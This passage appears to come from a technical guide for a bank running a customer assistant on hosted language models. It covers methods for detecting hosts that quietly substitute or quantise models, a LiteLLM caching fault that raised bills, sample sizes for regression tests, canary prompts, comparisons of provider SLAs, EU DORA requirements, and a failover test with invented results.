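Suppose two answers from the copy match at 30% of positions on average, two from the host match at 32%, and one from each match at 29.5%. The distance *D* is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.295 = 0.03. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates *D*. If hardly any shuffles give a *D* as large as 0.03, the host probably isn't running the model in the same way. In simulations, the test typically detected quantisation or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time.

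In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (services that each offer one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would have. At the 1% significance level they used, well under one endpoint would be expected to fail by chance. Each audit cost less than $1.

A difference doesn't prove that answers are worse or that there was fraud. On programming tasks, the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The researchers disclose that Liang also co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. The results describe services as they were more than two years ago, and some hosts now publish more detail. For example, Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the reduced precision at which the company serves a Kimi model added on 5 November.

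### Catching a host that substitutes a cheaper model

A dishonest host could send only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantised version. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model.

Simpler checks did badly too. Classifiers that tried to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Looking for exact matches didn't help either, because even with randomness switched off, none of the hosts' answers to 100 prompts were identical to those from the researchers' own copies.

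Honest hosts can also look suspicious because they choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and some add their own instructions to the prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that allows for this. It runs each of the host's answers through a trusted copy of the model to calculate how unlikely the answer's tokens are. An honest host's unusual settings shift the scores for the whole batch, so the method adjusts for that shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. It flags the host if the count exceeds a threshold based on many legitimate settings.

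With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' method had a false-positive rate of at most 7% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing in the main comparisons. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

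The new method was poor at detecting a substitute that was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. It also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids relying on text for this reason. It compares which tools models choose in set situations, and it told apart all 630 pairs of models tested.

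All these methods need a trusted reference. The bank can't download Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models, so it can only compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones, or with answers from the same model bought through another cloud company. Some providers also return the probability of each output token, which Cai and colleagues consider stronger evidence than text. But a provider can withhold these probabilities, and Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025.

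Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights being run. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. The provider has to cooperate, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. Attestation also wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's compiler bug, since a signed statement can correctly identify faulty software.

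The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three that sell access to well-known models where the makers don't offer it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that tries to recognise a model by its style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. The style test can't prove which model was running, and a broken connection could also lower a score. The bank can avoid the problem by buying from the maker or a documented cloud partner.

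### The LiteLLM cache fault: correct answers at a higher price

A change can also affect the bill without changing the answers. In July 2026, this happened to programmers who used Claude Code on Amazon's service through LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers had compromised in March.

Every new turn in a conversation resends all the earlier ones. To save work, the provider caches the text it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal input price for the part of the new request that matches it. The match has to start at the first word, so a change near the top makes everything after it count as new.

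In late May, Claude Code began inserting instructions in the middle of conversations, a change its changelog didn't mention. Older models rejected requests that contained these instructions. A LiteLLM customer wrote a fix that moved them to the top of the conversation, and LiteLLM included it in a release on 4 July. The fix stopped the errors, but a new instruction arrived about every three turns, and moving it to the top invalidated the cached conversation.

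According to LiteLLM, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Storing new text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. If all uncached text is charged at that rate, the input bill would rise to 3.4 to 4.5 times its earlier level. Total spending rose less, presumably because the output price hadn't changed.

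LiteLLM had tested the fix only with single messages, where the problem can't occur, and its tests didn't measure cache use. A customer noticed the cost on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a repair two days later. LiteLLM now runs a weekly test that uses long conversations and fails if spending or cache use moves outside its normal range.

The bank's daily spending limit would be a poor way to detect such a fault. If the limit were twice normal spending and costs tripled, the hosted model would stop two-thirds of the way through an average day. The bank should therefore track the cost per conversation and the cached share, and alert staff well before spending reaches the limit.

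### How many questions a regression test needs

A regression test checks whether something that used to work has got worse. Suppose the bank's assistant answers 90% of test questions correctly, and staff want to know if this falls to 85%. The number of questions for each measurement is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.90 and 0.85. A 5% significance level, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, gives 1.96. A power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, gives 0.84.

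$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

The bank needs about 680 fresh questions before the suspected change and another 680 after it. With 200 before and 200 after, it would notice the fall only a third of the time.

Reusing the same questions in each test can reduce the number needed to detect a change. If the changed model newly fails 7% of them and newly passes 2%, about 280 questions are enough. But a host could learn to recognise repeated questions, and the bank's developers might tune the assistant to them.

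A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The table compares four schedules for detecting the fall from 90% to 85%.

| Schedule | Significance level | False alarms a year | Chance of detection per test | Questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, tested daily | 5% | 18 | 33% | 73,000 |
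| 680 questions, tested daily | 5% | 18 | 80% | 248,000 |
| 1,280 questions, tested daily | 0.27% | 1 | 80% | 467,000 |
| 100 questions a day, tested weekly as one batch | 5% | 2.6 | 81% | 36,500 |

The weekly batch suits the bank best, although a fall in accuracy may go unnoticed for a week or two. Software can generate many of the questions from the current price list and check the answers. Staff should measure the baseline with several thousand questions, because a baseline skewed by chance would distort every later comparison.

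The same formula shows why Anthropic's routing error was so hard to detect. Suppose a misrouted answer was wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.84%, and detecting that drop would take about 560,000 questions. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,600 questions would have been enough. No number of single questions would reveal a bug that affects only long or resumed conversations, so the bank's test should include some conversations of both kinds.

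### Dated versions, retirement notices and canary prompts

Many providers put a date in a model's name, such as Mistral's mistral-small-2603, released in March 2026. tianpan.co's *The Model Migration That Broke Your Prompt Cache Without Warning* (2026) warns about general names ending in "latest", which move to each new version, as the labels on LiteLLM's Docker images do. The bank should use the dated name, just as it installs exact versions of its libraries.

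A dated model name identifies the weights at most, and other parts of the service can change under the same name. None of Anthropic's faults in 2025 involved a new model version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected three changes between June and December 2025 in a DeepSeek model that Fireworks hosted under a single dated name. It also found changes at xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

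An old model name can even lead to a different model. Together AI automatically sends requests for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to a 14-billion-parameter successor. In January 2026, another host, mittwald, redirected requests for two retired models, including a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whose replacement has 14 billion. martin-helmich, who reported this to a software project that connects to mittwald, saw "no immediate urgency" because requests still worked, but the bank would urgently need a new regression test after such a change.

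A retirement notice gives the date a model will be withdrawn, but it can't show how the replacement will handle the bank's questions. For larger changes, such as a new architecture or a price change of more than 10%, Together AI keeps the old and new models available for two weeks and leaves customers to switch. The bank can use that time to test both on the same questions, which is a better comparison than testing one now and the other later.

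The bank can detect unannounced changes with canary prompts, which are short fixed prompts it sends on a schedule. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make them very sensitive. The method sets the model's randomness to its minimum and searches for prompts that still produce different first words on repeated runs, because the model gives two words almost equal probability. A tiny change in the weights can break this tie, after which the model always produces the same word.

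One study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five prompts and three answers to each, and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's own list of changes confirmed one of these, a Mistral redirect. Checking every hour would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year. The endpoints mostly served inexpensive models, so the rate of change may differ for the large providers' main products.

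If all five prompts are evenly tied between two answers, the chance that every prompt gives three identical answers by luck is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Hourly checks would then raise about nine false alarms a year, and almost none if the bank waits for two consecutive alarms.

A canary prompt shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether customers' answers got worse. It can miss a fault that affects few requests, and it wouldn't have detected LiteLLM's cache problem. A separate search of 131 endpoints found no suitable prompts for 22% of them, and the method can't work if a provider hides the first words a model produces. Where the method works, the bank can run the canaries every hour and start an extra 680-question test only when a canary triggers an alarm, while the weekly test continues.

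## What service-level agreements for hosted models promise

If the bank's weekly test shows that its hosted model has got worse, the provider probably owes it nothing. Public service-level agreements (SLAs) for hosted models cover whether the service responds and sometimes how fast, but none covers answer quality. If a provider misses a target, such as 99.9% uptime, the usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on a later bill.

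### Five providers compared

Three large cloud companies publish full agreements. Microsoft's agreement (2025) covers models on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several makers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026, covers the Gemini models.

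OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* and *Fast mode for API Customers* give uptime and speed targets, but neither page defines downtime or sets out service credits. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the company's default service as having "best-effort availability", which is not a measurable commitment.

| | Microsoft | Google Cloud | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime target | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 99.9% | 99.9% | None for new customers |
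| Who is covered | Standard-tier users of models Microsoft sells directly | Gemini customers on Google's cloud | Every Bedrock account, region by region | Enterprise customers on Scale Tier or Fast mode | Nobody new; older Priority Tier contracts have a 99.5% target |
| Downtime | Share of requests that fail, averaged over every minute | More than 5% of requests fail for at least 5 minutes in a row | Share of requests that return a 500 error, averaged over 5-minute intervals | No public definition | No public definition |
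| Rate-limit errors | Don't count | Don't count | Don't count | No public terms | No public terms |
| Speed | Counts for reserved capacity | Counts for reserved capacity on three Gemini 2.5 models | Doesn't count | Target for GPT-5.6 and earlier | No public target |
| Answer quality | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | No public commitment | No public commitment |
| Uptime credit | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | Depends on the contract | None published |
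| Claim deadline | 60 days after the incident | 30 days after becoming eligible | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | No public terms | No public terms |
| Other exclusions | Previews; causes outside Microsoft's control | Previews; requests that use Google Search | Repeated model crashes; an "inoperable model" | No public terms | No public terms |

Anyone can pay extra for OpenAI's Fast mode, but OpenAI limits its uptime and speed promises to Enterprise customers. Only those customers can buy Scale Tier, which reserves capacity. In July 2026, the smallest Scale Tier purchase for GPT-5.5 cost $22,500, or $750 a day for the minimum of 30 days. OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* still reads "We will be publishing SLAs".

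Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, and that tier doesn't support its newest models. A bank that wants Claude with a published uptime commitment could buy it through Bedrock. But that commitment excludes failures caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working, though a customer might well call those outages. AWS also sells reserved capacity on Bedrock, which "targets 99.5% uptime for model response", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). That is lower than the 99.9% in the general agreement, but the two figures may measure different things.

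### What the percentages allow

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. An uptime of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours and 99% allows 7.2 hours.

A 95% uptime target allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Google applies this target to models it designates "for shorter availability". It added the target in the June version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*; the version of 19 May 2026 did not include it. Customers qualify for a credit only when Google misses its target, so one of these models could be down for 36 hours in a month without Google owing a credit. The bank should check which class a model belongs to before choosing it.

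A four-hour outage reduces the month's uptime to 99.44%. All three cloud companies would then give a 10% credit under their standard targets, so a customer with a $50,000 bill would receive $5,000, whatever it lost. The credit would be the same for a seven-hour outage. The bank's loss is likely to be much larger than its credit, because losing a customer assistant can cost far more than running it. The bank put the cost of an outage at £20,000. If it pays £5,000 a month for the model, a 10% credit is worth £500.

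### How definitions change the result

The same failure can lead to very different credits. The table assumes steady traffic on an ordinary pay-as-you-go service with the standard targets, where failed requests return a 500 error.

| Failure in a 30-day month | Microsoft | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of requests fail all month | 25% | None | 25% |
| 6% of requests fail all month | 25% | 50% | 100% |
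| 100 complete outages of 4 minutes each | 10% | None | 10% |
| Every answer takes ten times as long | None | None | None |

The results in the second column follow from Google's thresholds. A steady 4% error rate doesn't count as downtime because it stays below Google's 5% limit, and a four-minute outage is too short to count. At a steady 6%, every minute of the month counts as downtime. The other two companies average the errors, which is closer to what a customer experiences.

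Microsoft and AWS also treat a minute or interval in which the customer sent no requests as free of errors. This works against customers with a good fallback. Suppose the hosted model is down for four hours and the bank's gateway switches to the fallback after ten minutes. The bank sends the provider nothing for the remaining 3 hours 50 minutes, so the outage counts as ten minutes of downtime, which gives an uptime of 99.98% and no credit. The gateway can keep a record of the outage by sending the failed model one short test request every minute, which also lets staff see when the service is back.

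The period over which a provider calculates uptime can also affect whether a customer gets a credit. For pay-as-you-go services, Microsoft uses the 30 days up to and including the first day of the incident. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was degraded in seven Azure regions from 23:20 UTC on the 9th until 19:32 on the 10th, according to Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) incident* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notice. Only 40 minutes of the incident fell on the first day. If the clause is read literally, uptime would be at least 99.907% even if every request had failed, just above the level at which Microsoft pays. Microsoft may not apply its clause this way, and a customer should ask before signing. If the whole incident counted, an average error rate of 3.6% over the 20 hours would earn a 10% credit, and one of 36% would earn a 25% credit.

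Rate limits are another gap, because a provider short of capacity can refuse requests with a rate-limit error (normally code 429), which doesn't count towards downtime as a server error would. The customer gets no answer in either case. AWS counts only requests that return "a 500 error code", so a customer should ask whether related codes such as 503 qualify.

### Speed targets

Providers that promise speed usually promise an output rate, which is easier to meet than a response time. Microsoft measures tokens per second after the first token, while Google starts measuring at the first token that isn't part of the model's reasoning. A service could therefore take a minute to start responding and still meet its target, provided it then generated tokens quickly.

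Google and OpenAI also measure speed by the median over five minutes, so nearly half the answers in every five-minute period could miss the target without breaching the agreement. The speed promises mostly cover older models. OpenAI's November 2026 price list gives GPT-6 and its successors an uptime target but no speed target.

*The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for buyers, calculates that a 600-token answer takes 24 seconds at 25 tokens per second, the Microsoft target it lists for GPT-4o. It advises buyers to ask which credit applies when Microsoft misses such a target. Microsoft's December 2025 terms give a 10% credit if the model meets the target in fewer than 99% of minutes. They also set a shorter claim deadline than the one Redress Compliance gives. Because summaries go out of date, a buyer should work from the agreement attached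 to its own contract.

### Services in series and backups

Suppose an assistant needs a hosted model, a ticketing service and a sign-in service, and each is up 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up together 0.999³ of the time, or about 99.7%. The assistant would then be down for about 130 minutes a month, roughly three times as long as any one service.

Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* advises against this multiplication because services rarely fail independently and each agreement has its own definitions and exclusions. The first objection matters less here, because overlapping failures reduce total downtime, and 130 minutes is already close to the worst case for three services that each just reach 99.9%. Treating the targets as forecasts is a greater mistake, since each is only the level below which a provider owes a credit.

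Shared failures make backups much less useful. Two independent services that are each up 99% of the time would both be down only 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes a month. If a common cause also stops both for 0.2% of the time, it adds 86 minutes a month.

Such causes are common within one provider. On 27 February 2026, Google changed a safety filter that all its Gemini models use, and errors rose for 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). An application that used one Gemini model as a backup for another could have had errors from both. On 22 September, Anthropic's *Claude Status* reported errors in Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 at the same time. Opus 5 was still affected 38 minutes after the first notice. A model from another provider is a better backup than another model from the same provider, although both providers may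 rent servers from the same cloud company.

### Published uptime and one customer's experience

Anthropic reported about 99.05% uptime for its API, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, over the 90 days to late April 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, calls this substandard for business services. It is also below the 99.5% target for Anthropic's Priority Tier, though priority customers may have had better service than the average.

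If those 20 hours had been spread evenly over three months, a customer on any of the three cloud companies' standard terms would have earned a 10% credit each month, or $15,000 in total on a $50,000 monthly bill. If they had all fallen in one month, that month's uptime would have been about 97%, and the customer would have earned a single 25% credit, or $12,500. The customer would have received less for one 20-hour outage, even though most businesses would find that far worse than several short ones.

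A provider's overall uptime figure can be far from what one customer sees. OpenAI's *gpt-4o-mini high error rate* (2026), a status notice from June, warns that OpenAI's availability figures combine all its tiers, models and types of error. Suppose a model that handles 2% of a provider's traffic is down for ten hours in a month. If the provider weights its figure by traffic, it reports 99.97% uptime for the month, but customers who use only that model had 98.6%.

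Slow answers may not appear in an uptime figure. On 29 May 2026, Azure's OpenAI service had delays and intermittent failures worldwide for 7 hours 26 minutes, from 09:39 to 17:05 UTC (Pingoru, *Microsoft incident · via Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI)*, 2026). Late answers counted as successes, and pay-as-you-go customers would have needed an average error rate of about 10% over that time to earn any credit.

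### What outage studies add

An uptime figure also doesn't show whether a service has frequent short outages or rare long ones. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu et al., 2025) studied eight services from three providers. It found that failures of OpenAI's ChatGPT took longer to resolve than those of Anthropic's Claude but happened less often. OpenAI was also better at keeping a failure in one service from affecting its others. Both companies have changed their systems since, so the ranking may no longer hold. The distinction is still useful to the bank because a working fallback copes well with one long outage, but frequent short ones make it switch back and forth.

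*Enhancing Reliability in AI Inference Services* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, classifies the causes of incidents inside a provider and tests the classification on 156 severe incidents. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, and about 40% of those were timeouts, so roughly a quarter of the incidents involved requests that got no answer in time. An SLA may not count these timeouts. If the customer's software stops waiting first, the provider may never return an error code, and Google excludes errors caused by the customer setting a time limit shorter than Google's default.

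Microsoft's monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents automatically, and customers or staff had to notice the rest. About 28% needed an urgent software fix. Engineers resolved many of the others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity. A second study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), covers four years of incidents at a large cloud provider. It includes poor-quality output among the problems that distinguish these services from ordinary cloud services, although the public SLAs offer no compensation for it.

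### The provider's case for narrow promises

Providers have good reasons to refuse to cover customers' losses. A provider charges the same price for a prompt whether the customer is writing a poem or running a hospital's switchboard, and it can't tell how much an outage would cost each customer. An outage also affects thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk hard to insure. If the provider had to compensate everyone in full, it would raise its prices, and customers who had built a fallback would be paying for those who hadn't.

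Some exclusions are fair. If rate-limit errors always counted as downtime, a customer could create downtime by sending more requests than it had paid for. Answer quality has no agreed measure, and a bank and a novelist would score the same reply differently. A general promise about response times would also be difficult, because a request may contain ten words or a whole book.

These arguments don't justify leaving downtime undefined, as OpenAI does publicly. They also don't explain why rate-limit errors shouldn't count when the customer is within its purchased quota, or why a customer has to prove an outage that the provider's servers recorded. AWS requires request logs and a list of every five-minute interval with errors before it pays. Fewer customers will claim under such rules, which weakens the provider's incentive to prevent outages.

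### How to assess an agreement

The bank should start by taking its own measurements of the service. Every request already passes through its gateway, which can record the time, the model and region, any error code, the wait for the first word and the speed after that. The gateway should log rate-limit errors separately from server errors. Each month, staff can then calculate uptime by the provider's formula to see whether the bank can claim under the agreement. They can also check whether the service is good enough by calculating the share of customers who got an answer within, say, ten seconds.

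A provider's own tools may not be enough to check the speed it promises. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who paid for the faster tier complained that they couldn't check its speed. An OpenAI employee replied that the speed guarantee depended on the type of contract and that a dashboard was coming, and a later post links to one. Another participant recommended routing all requests through one's own server and timing them there.

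The log should also record which tier handled each request. OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests to its standard service if a customer's traffic rises too quickly. A sudden switch from another provider during an outage could trigger this. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the original response shows which tier the request used, and the project's current settings can't establish it afterwards.

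A claim needs evidence that staff can collect only during the incident. Microsoft asks for the duration, the affected resources, the errors, and the number and location of affected users. Redress Compliance recommends opening a support case during the outage, even if the provider's status page already shows it. Google's 30-day deadline is the shortest of the three, so the bank should prepare every claim to meet it. AWS tells customers to remove sensitive information from the logs they submit, which is easier if the bank keeps timings and error codes separate from conversations.

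In 12 to 18 contract reviews, Redress Compliance found that buyers had spent most of their negotiating time on the 99.9% uptime commitment. The later incidents that did measurable damage all involved slow answers from a service that stayed up. The consultancy sells negotiating advice and its sample is small, but the May incident on Azure fits the pattern. A buyer with some bargaining power should therefore ask for a limit on the wait for the first word, a minimum notice period before the provider retires a model, and a clause that counts rate-limit errors within the buyer's quota as downtime. If the contract refers to a published table of speed targets, it should name the version in force at signing so the provider can't lower the target by changing the table.

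The right to cancel the contract may be worth more than any of these. Microsoft, Google and AWS all make credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy", though AWS allows for other terms in the main contract. A customer with a one-year commitment could have an outage every month and still have no right to cancel because of it. The bank could ask for the right to cancel without penalty if the provider misses its target in, for example, three months out of six.

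Credits are best treated as a small, uncertain discount. If a provider misses its target in three months out of ten and owes 10% each time, the credits are worth about 3% of the bill, or an average of $1,500 a month on $50,000, and only if staff claim every one. The size of the credits also gives some indication of how much a provider is prepared to risk. When monthly uptime falls below 95%, AWS credits the whole bill, Google half and Microsoft a quarter. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol in that mode at twice the standard rate. No likely credit could recover that difference, so the higher price is worth paying only if the customer's own measurements show faster answers or fewer failures.

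## Testing whether a provider can fail or be replaced

Service credits don't keep the bank's assistant running, so the bank needs to test whether it could manage without its provider. A short outage is much easier to handle than a permanent loss, because a weaker fallback may be enough until the usual model comes back. If the provider closes, retires the model or gets into a dispute with a government, the substitute has to fully replace the original model, and staff need time to adapt prompts, tests and contracts to it.

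European financial law requires firms to prepare for a provider failing and for having to replace one. The US Defense Department had to make a permanent change of provider in 2026, when its leaders ordered it to remove Anthropic's models.

### What DORA requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It would cover the bank in this example if the bank had an EU subsidiary. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), places the heaviest duties on services that support a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. An assistant that answers questions about fees probably doesn't support such a function if staff can take over, but it might if it became the main way to block a stolen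 card.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, mark the ones that support critical functions, and give the register to its supervisor on request. For critical functions, the register also lists the important subcontractors. The bank's register would include the model provider, the ticketing company and the analytics firm. It wouldn't include LiteLLM or the open-weight model, because the bank downloaded both without buying a service. The register would omit the bank's highest-ranked threat, so staff would also need an inventory of software and models.

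Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must assess concentration risk by checking whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on the same provider or a closely connected one. It then weighs the costs and benefits of alternatives. If the bank's hosted model and its ticketing service both ran on Amazon's cloud, a failure there would likely disrupt both, even though the bank had separate contracts for them.

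DORA also prescribes contract terms. The table gives the main ones, with an interpretation for hosted models.

| Required term | Which contracts | Application to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of the service and data, with notice before a change | All | Includes any region that takes overflow traffic |
| Return of data if the provider fails or the contract ends | All | Covers fine-tuning data and stored conversations |
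| Help during an incident, free or at a price set in advance | All | The provider helps identify which answers a fault affected |
| Termination rights and notice periods | All | The bank can leave after a serious breach |
| Precise performance targets | Critical functions | Could include accuracy on an agreed set of questions |
| Warning of developments that could affect the service | Critical functions | Should cover model retirements and replacements |
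| Rights of access, inspection and audit | Critical functions | The parties can agree on other evidence if an inspection would affect other customers |
| Transition period on exit | Critical functions | The provider keeps running the old model while the bank moves |

Public SLAs don't cover answer quality, so a firm that uses a hosted model for a critical function will probably have to negotiate a quality target with the provider.

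For critical functions, the firm also needs an exit plan that lets it leave a provider without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or harming its service to clients. The firm has to identify alternatives and plan how it would move its data to another provider or bring the work in-house. DORA requires firms to test these plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically, but it doesn't define what counts as passing. Under a lenient reading, a meeting in which managers talk through the plan could be enough, but it wouldn't reveal technical problems such as the substitute model formatting its tool requests differently.

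### Threat-led penetration testing

A threat-led penetration test is a controlled attack on a firm's live systems, based on intelligence about the criminals or states most likely to target it. Supervisors choose which firms must do one, according to each firm's importance and technology risks. Those firms normally test at least every three years, and a supplementary regulation from 2025 requires the active attack to last at least 12 weeks.

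A provider takes part in the test when its systems are in scope. The firm works out which critical functions to include, and its supervisor approves the scope. The firm must then arrange for the provider to participate, and it remains fully responsible for the test. This is why DORA requires contracts for critical functions to oblige the provider to cooperate with these tests.

Attacking a provider's live servers in a test could harm its customers outside finance. If the test is likely to affect the quality or security of those customers' service, or the confidentiality of their data, the financial firm and the provider can agree in writing to a pooled test. The provider hires an outside tester, one designated financial firm directs the work, and several financial firms that use the provider take part. The pooled test counts as each participating financial firm's own test.

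Pooled penetration testing suits hosted models because dozens of banks would otherwise each attack the same service. But a pooled test of the provider can't show whether one bank's gateway leaks its key or whether its ticketing tool acts on malicious instructions in a comment. No penetration test shows whether the bank could work without the provider for a month.

### Which providers are critical

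The registers also help supervisors find companies on which the whole financial sector depends. On 18 November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, named the first 19 critical providers. They started with data from firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says they use four criteria, which the regulation lists as the effect of a large failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the provider, firms' reliance on it for critical functions, and the difficulty of replacing it.

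Six of the 19 mainly sell cloud services or business software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP. Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services run or build systems for clients. Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Equinix and InterXion provide networks or data centres, and Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business serve financial firms directly.

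This first list included no specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but they qualified as suppliers of much more than AI. The specialists' absence doesn't prove that banks could easily replace their models, because many banks buy Claude or GPT through a cloud company, and the register then shows a direct contract with the cloud company.

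Providers designated as critical face inspections, annual risk analyses and reporting duties. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the supervisory staff at about 30, or fewer than two people per provider, and notes that designation doesn't change financial firms' own responsibilities. As a last resort, national authorities can order firms to suspend their use of a critical provider's service, so a European bank could also lose a provider by government decision.

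The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", in force since 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must identify the resources behind its important services, test them against severe disruption and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to start. British banks must also set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption they can allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. The impact tolerance is a good starting point for testing the bank's assistant.

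### A failover test for the bank's assistant

Failover means switching to a substitute when a component fails. The bank first sets two limits. Customers may go without the assistant for at most 30 minutes, because after that the phone queue grows faster than staff can clear it. The fallback must answer at least 85% of test questions correctly during an outage, while a permanent replacement would have to reach the usual 90%.

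Next, staff put a stand-in for the provider behind the gateway and use it to simulate faults. They do this first on a test system, then on the live one at a quiet hour, with extra people answering the phones.

| Fault | What the stand-in does | What staff want to see |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Returns a server error to every request | The gateway switches within two minutes |
| Slowness | Waits 60 seconds before each answer | The gateway gives up after ten seconds and switches |
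| Rate limits | Refuses half the requests | The gateway sends the refused requests to the fallback |
| Broken answer | Stops halfway through a reply | The application discards the fragment and asks again |
| Two faults at once | Returns errors while the gateway's cache is also down | The gateway's memory use stays level for an hour |

A slow provider can do more damage than one that fails immediately. The number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request takes. If the gateway receives five requests a second and each takes four seconds, it handles 20 at once. If each takes 60 seconds, it has to hold 300 and may run out of connections even though the provider hasn't returned any errors.

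Retries add to the provider's load. If the gateway tries each failed request three more times, the provider receives four times the normal traffic. If the application also retries three times, one question can produce 16 requests. Staff should therefore allow retries in either the gateway or the application, but not both.

Once the fallback has taken over, staff rerun the 680-question accuracy test. The fallback has to score a little over 87% for staff to be about 95% confident that its true rate is above 85%, because a score of exactly 85% could be due to luck. They also measure its speed at full load, since a model that answers one tester in three seconds may take far longer with a hundred customers waiting.

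The substitute also needs the same limits as the usual model, so staff repeat their earlier tests of the ticket key and of the rule about fees and deadlines. If the substitute were another company's hosted model, they would need to confirm where that company processes prompts, how long it keeps them and whether the bank's privacy notice allows the transfer.

The switch back to the original provider is worth testing separately. A provider that has just recovered may fail again, so the gateway waits for 15 minutes of successful test requests and then returns a tenth of the traffic first. Testers keep some long conversations going from before the outage until after the switch back. They record when each fault began, when the gateway detected it, when customers got answers again and when normal service resumed.

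The results below are invented, like the bank.

| Measurement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First error to switch | 2 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Start of slowness to switch | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Fallback's correct answers | A little over 87% | 88% |
| Successful requests for another customer's ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Long conversations that survive the return | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

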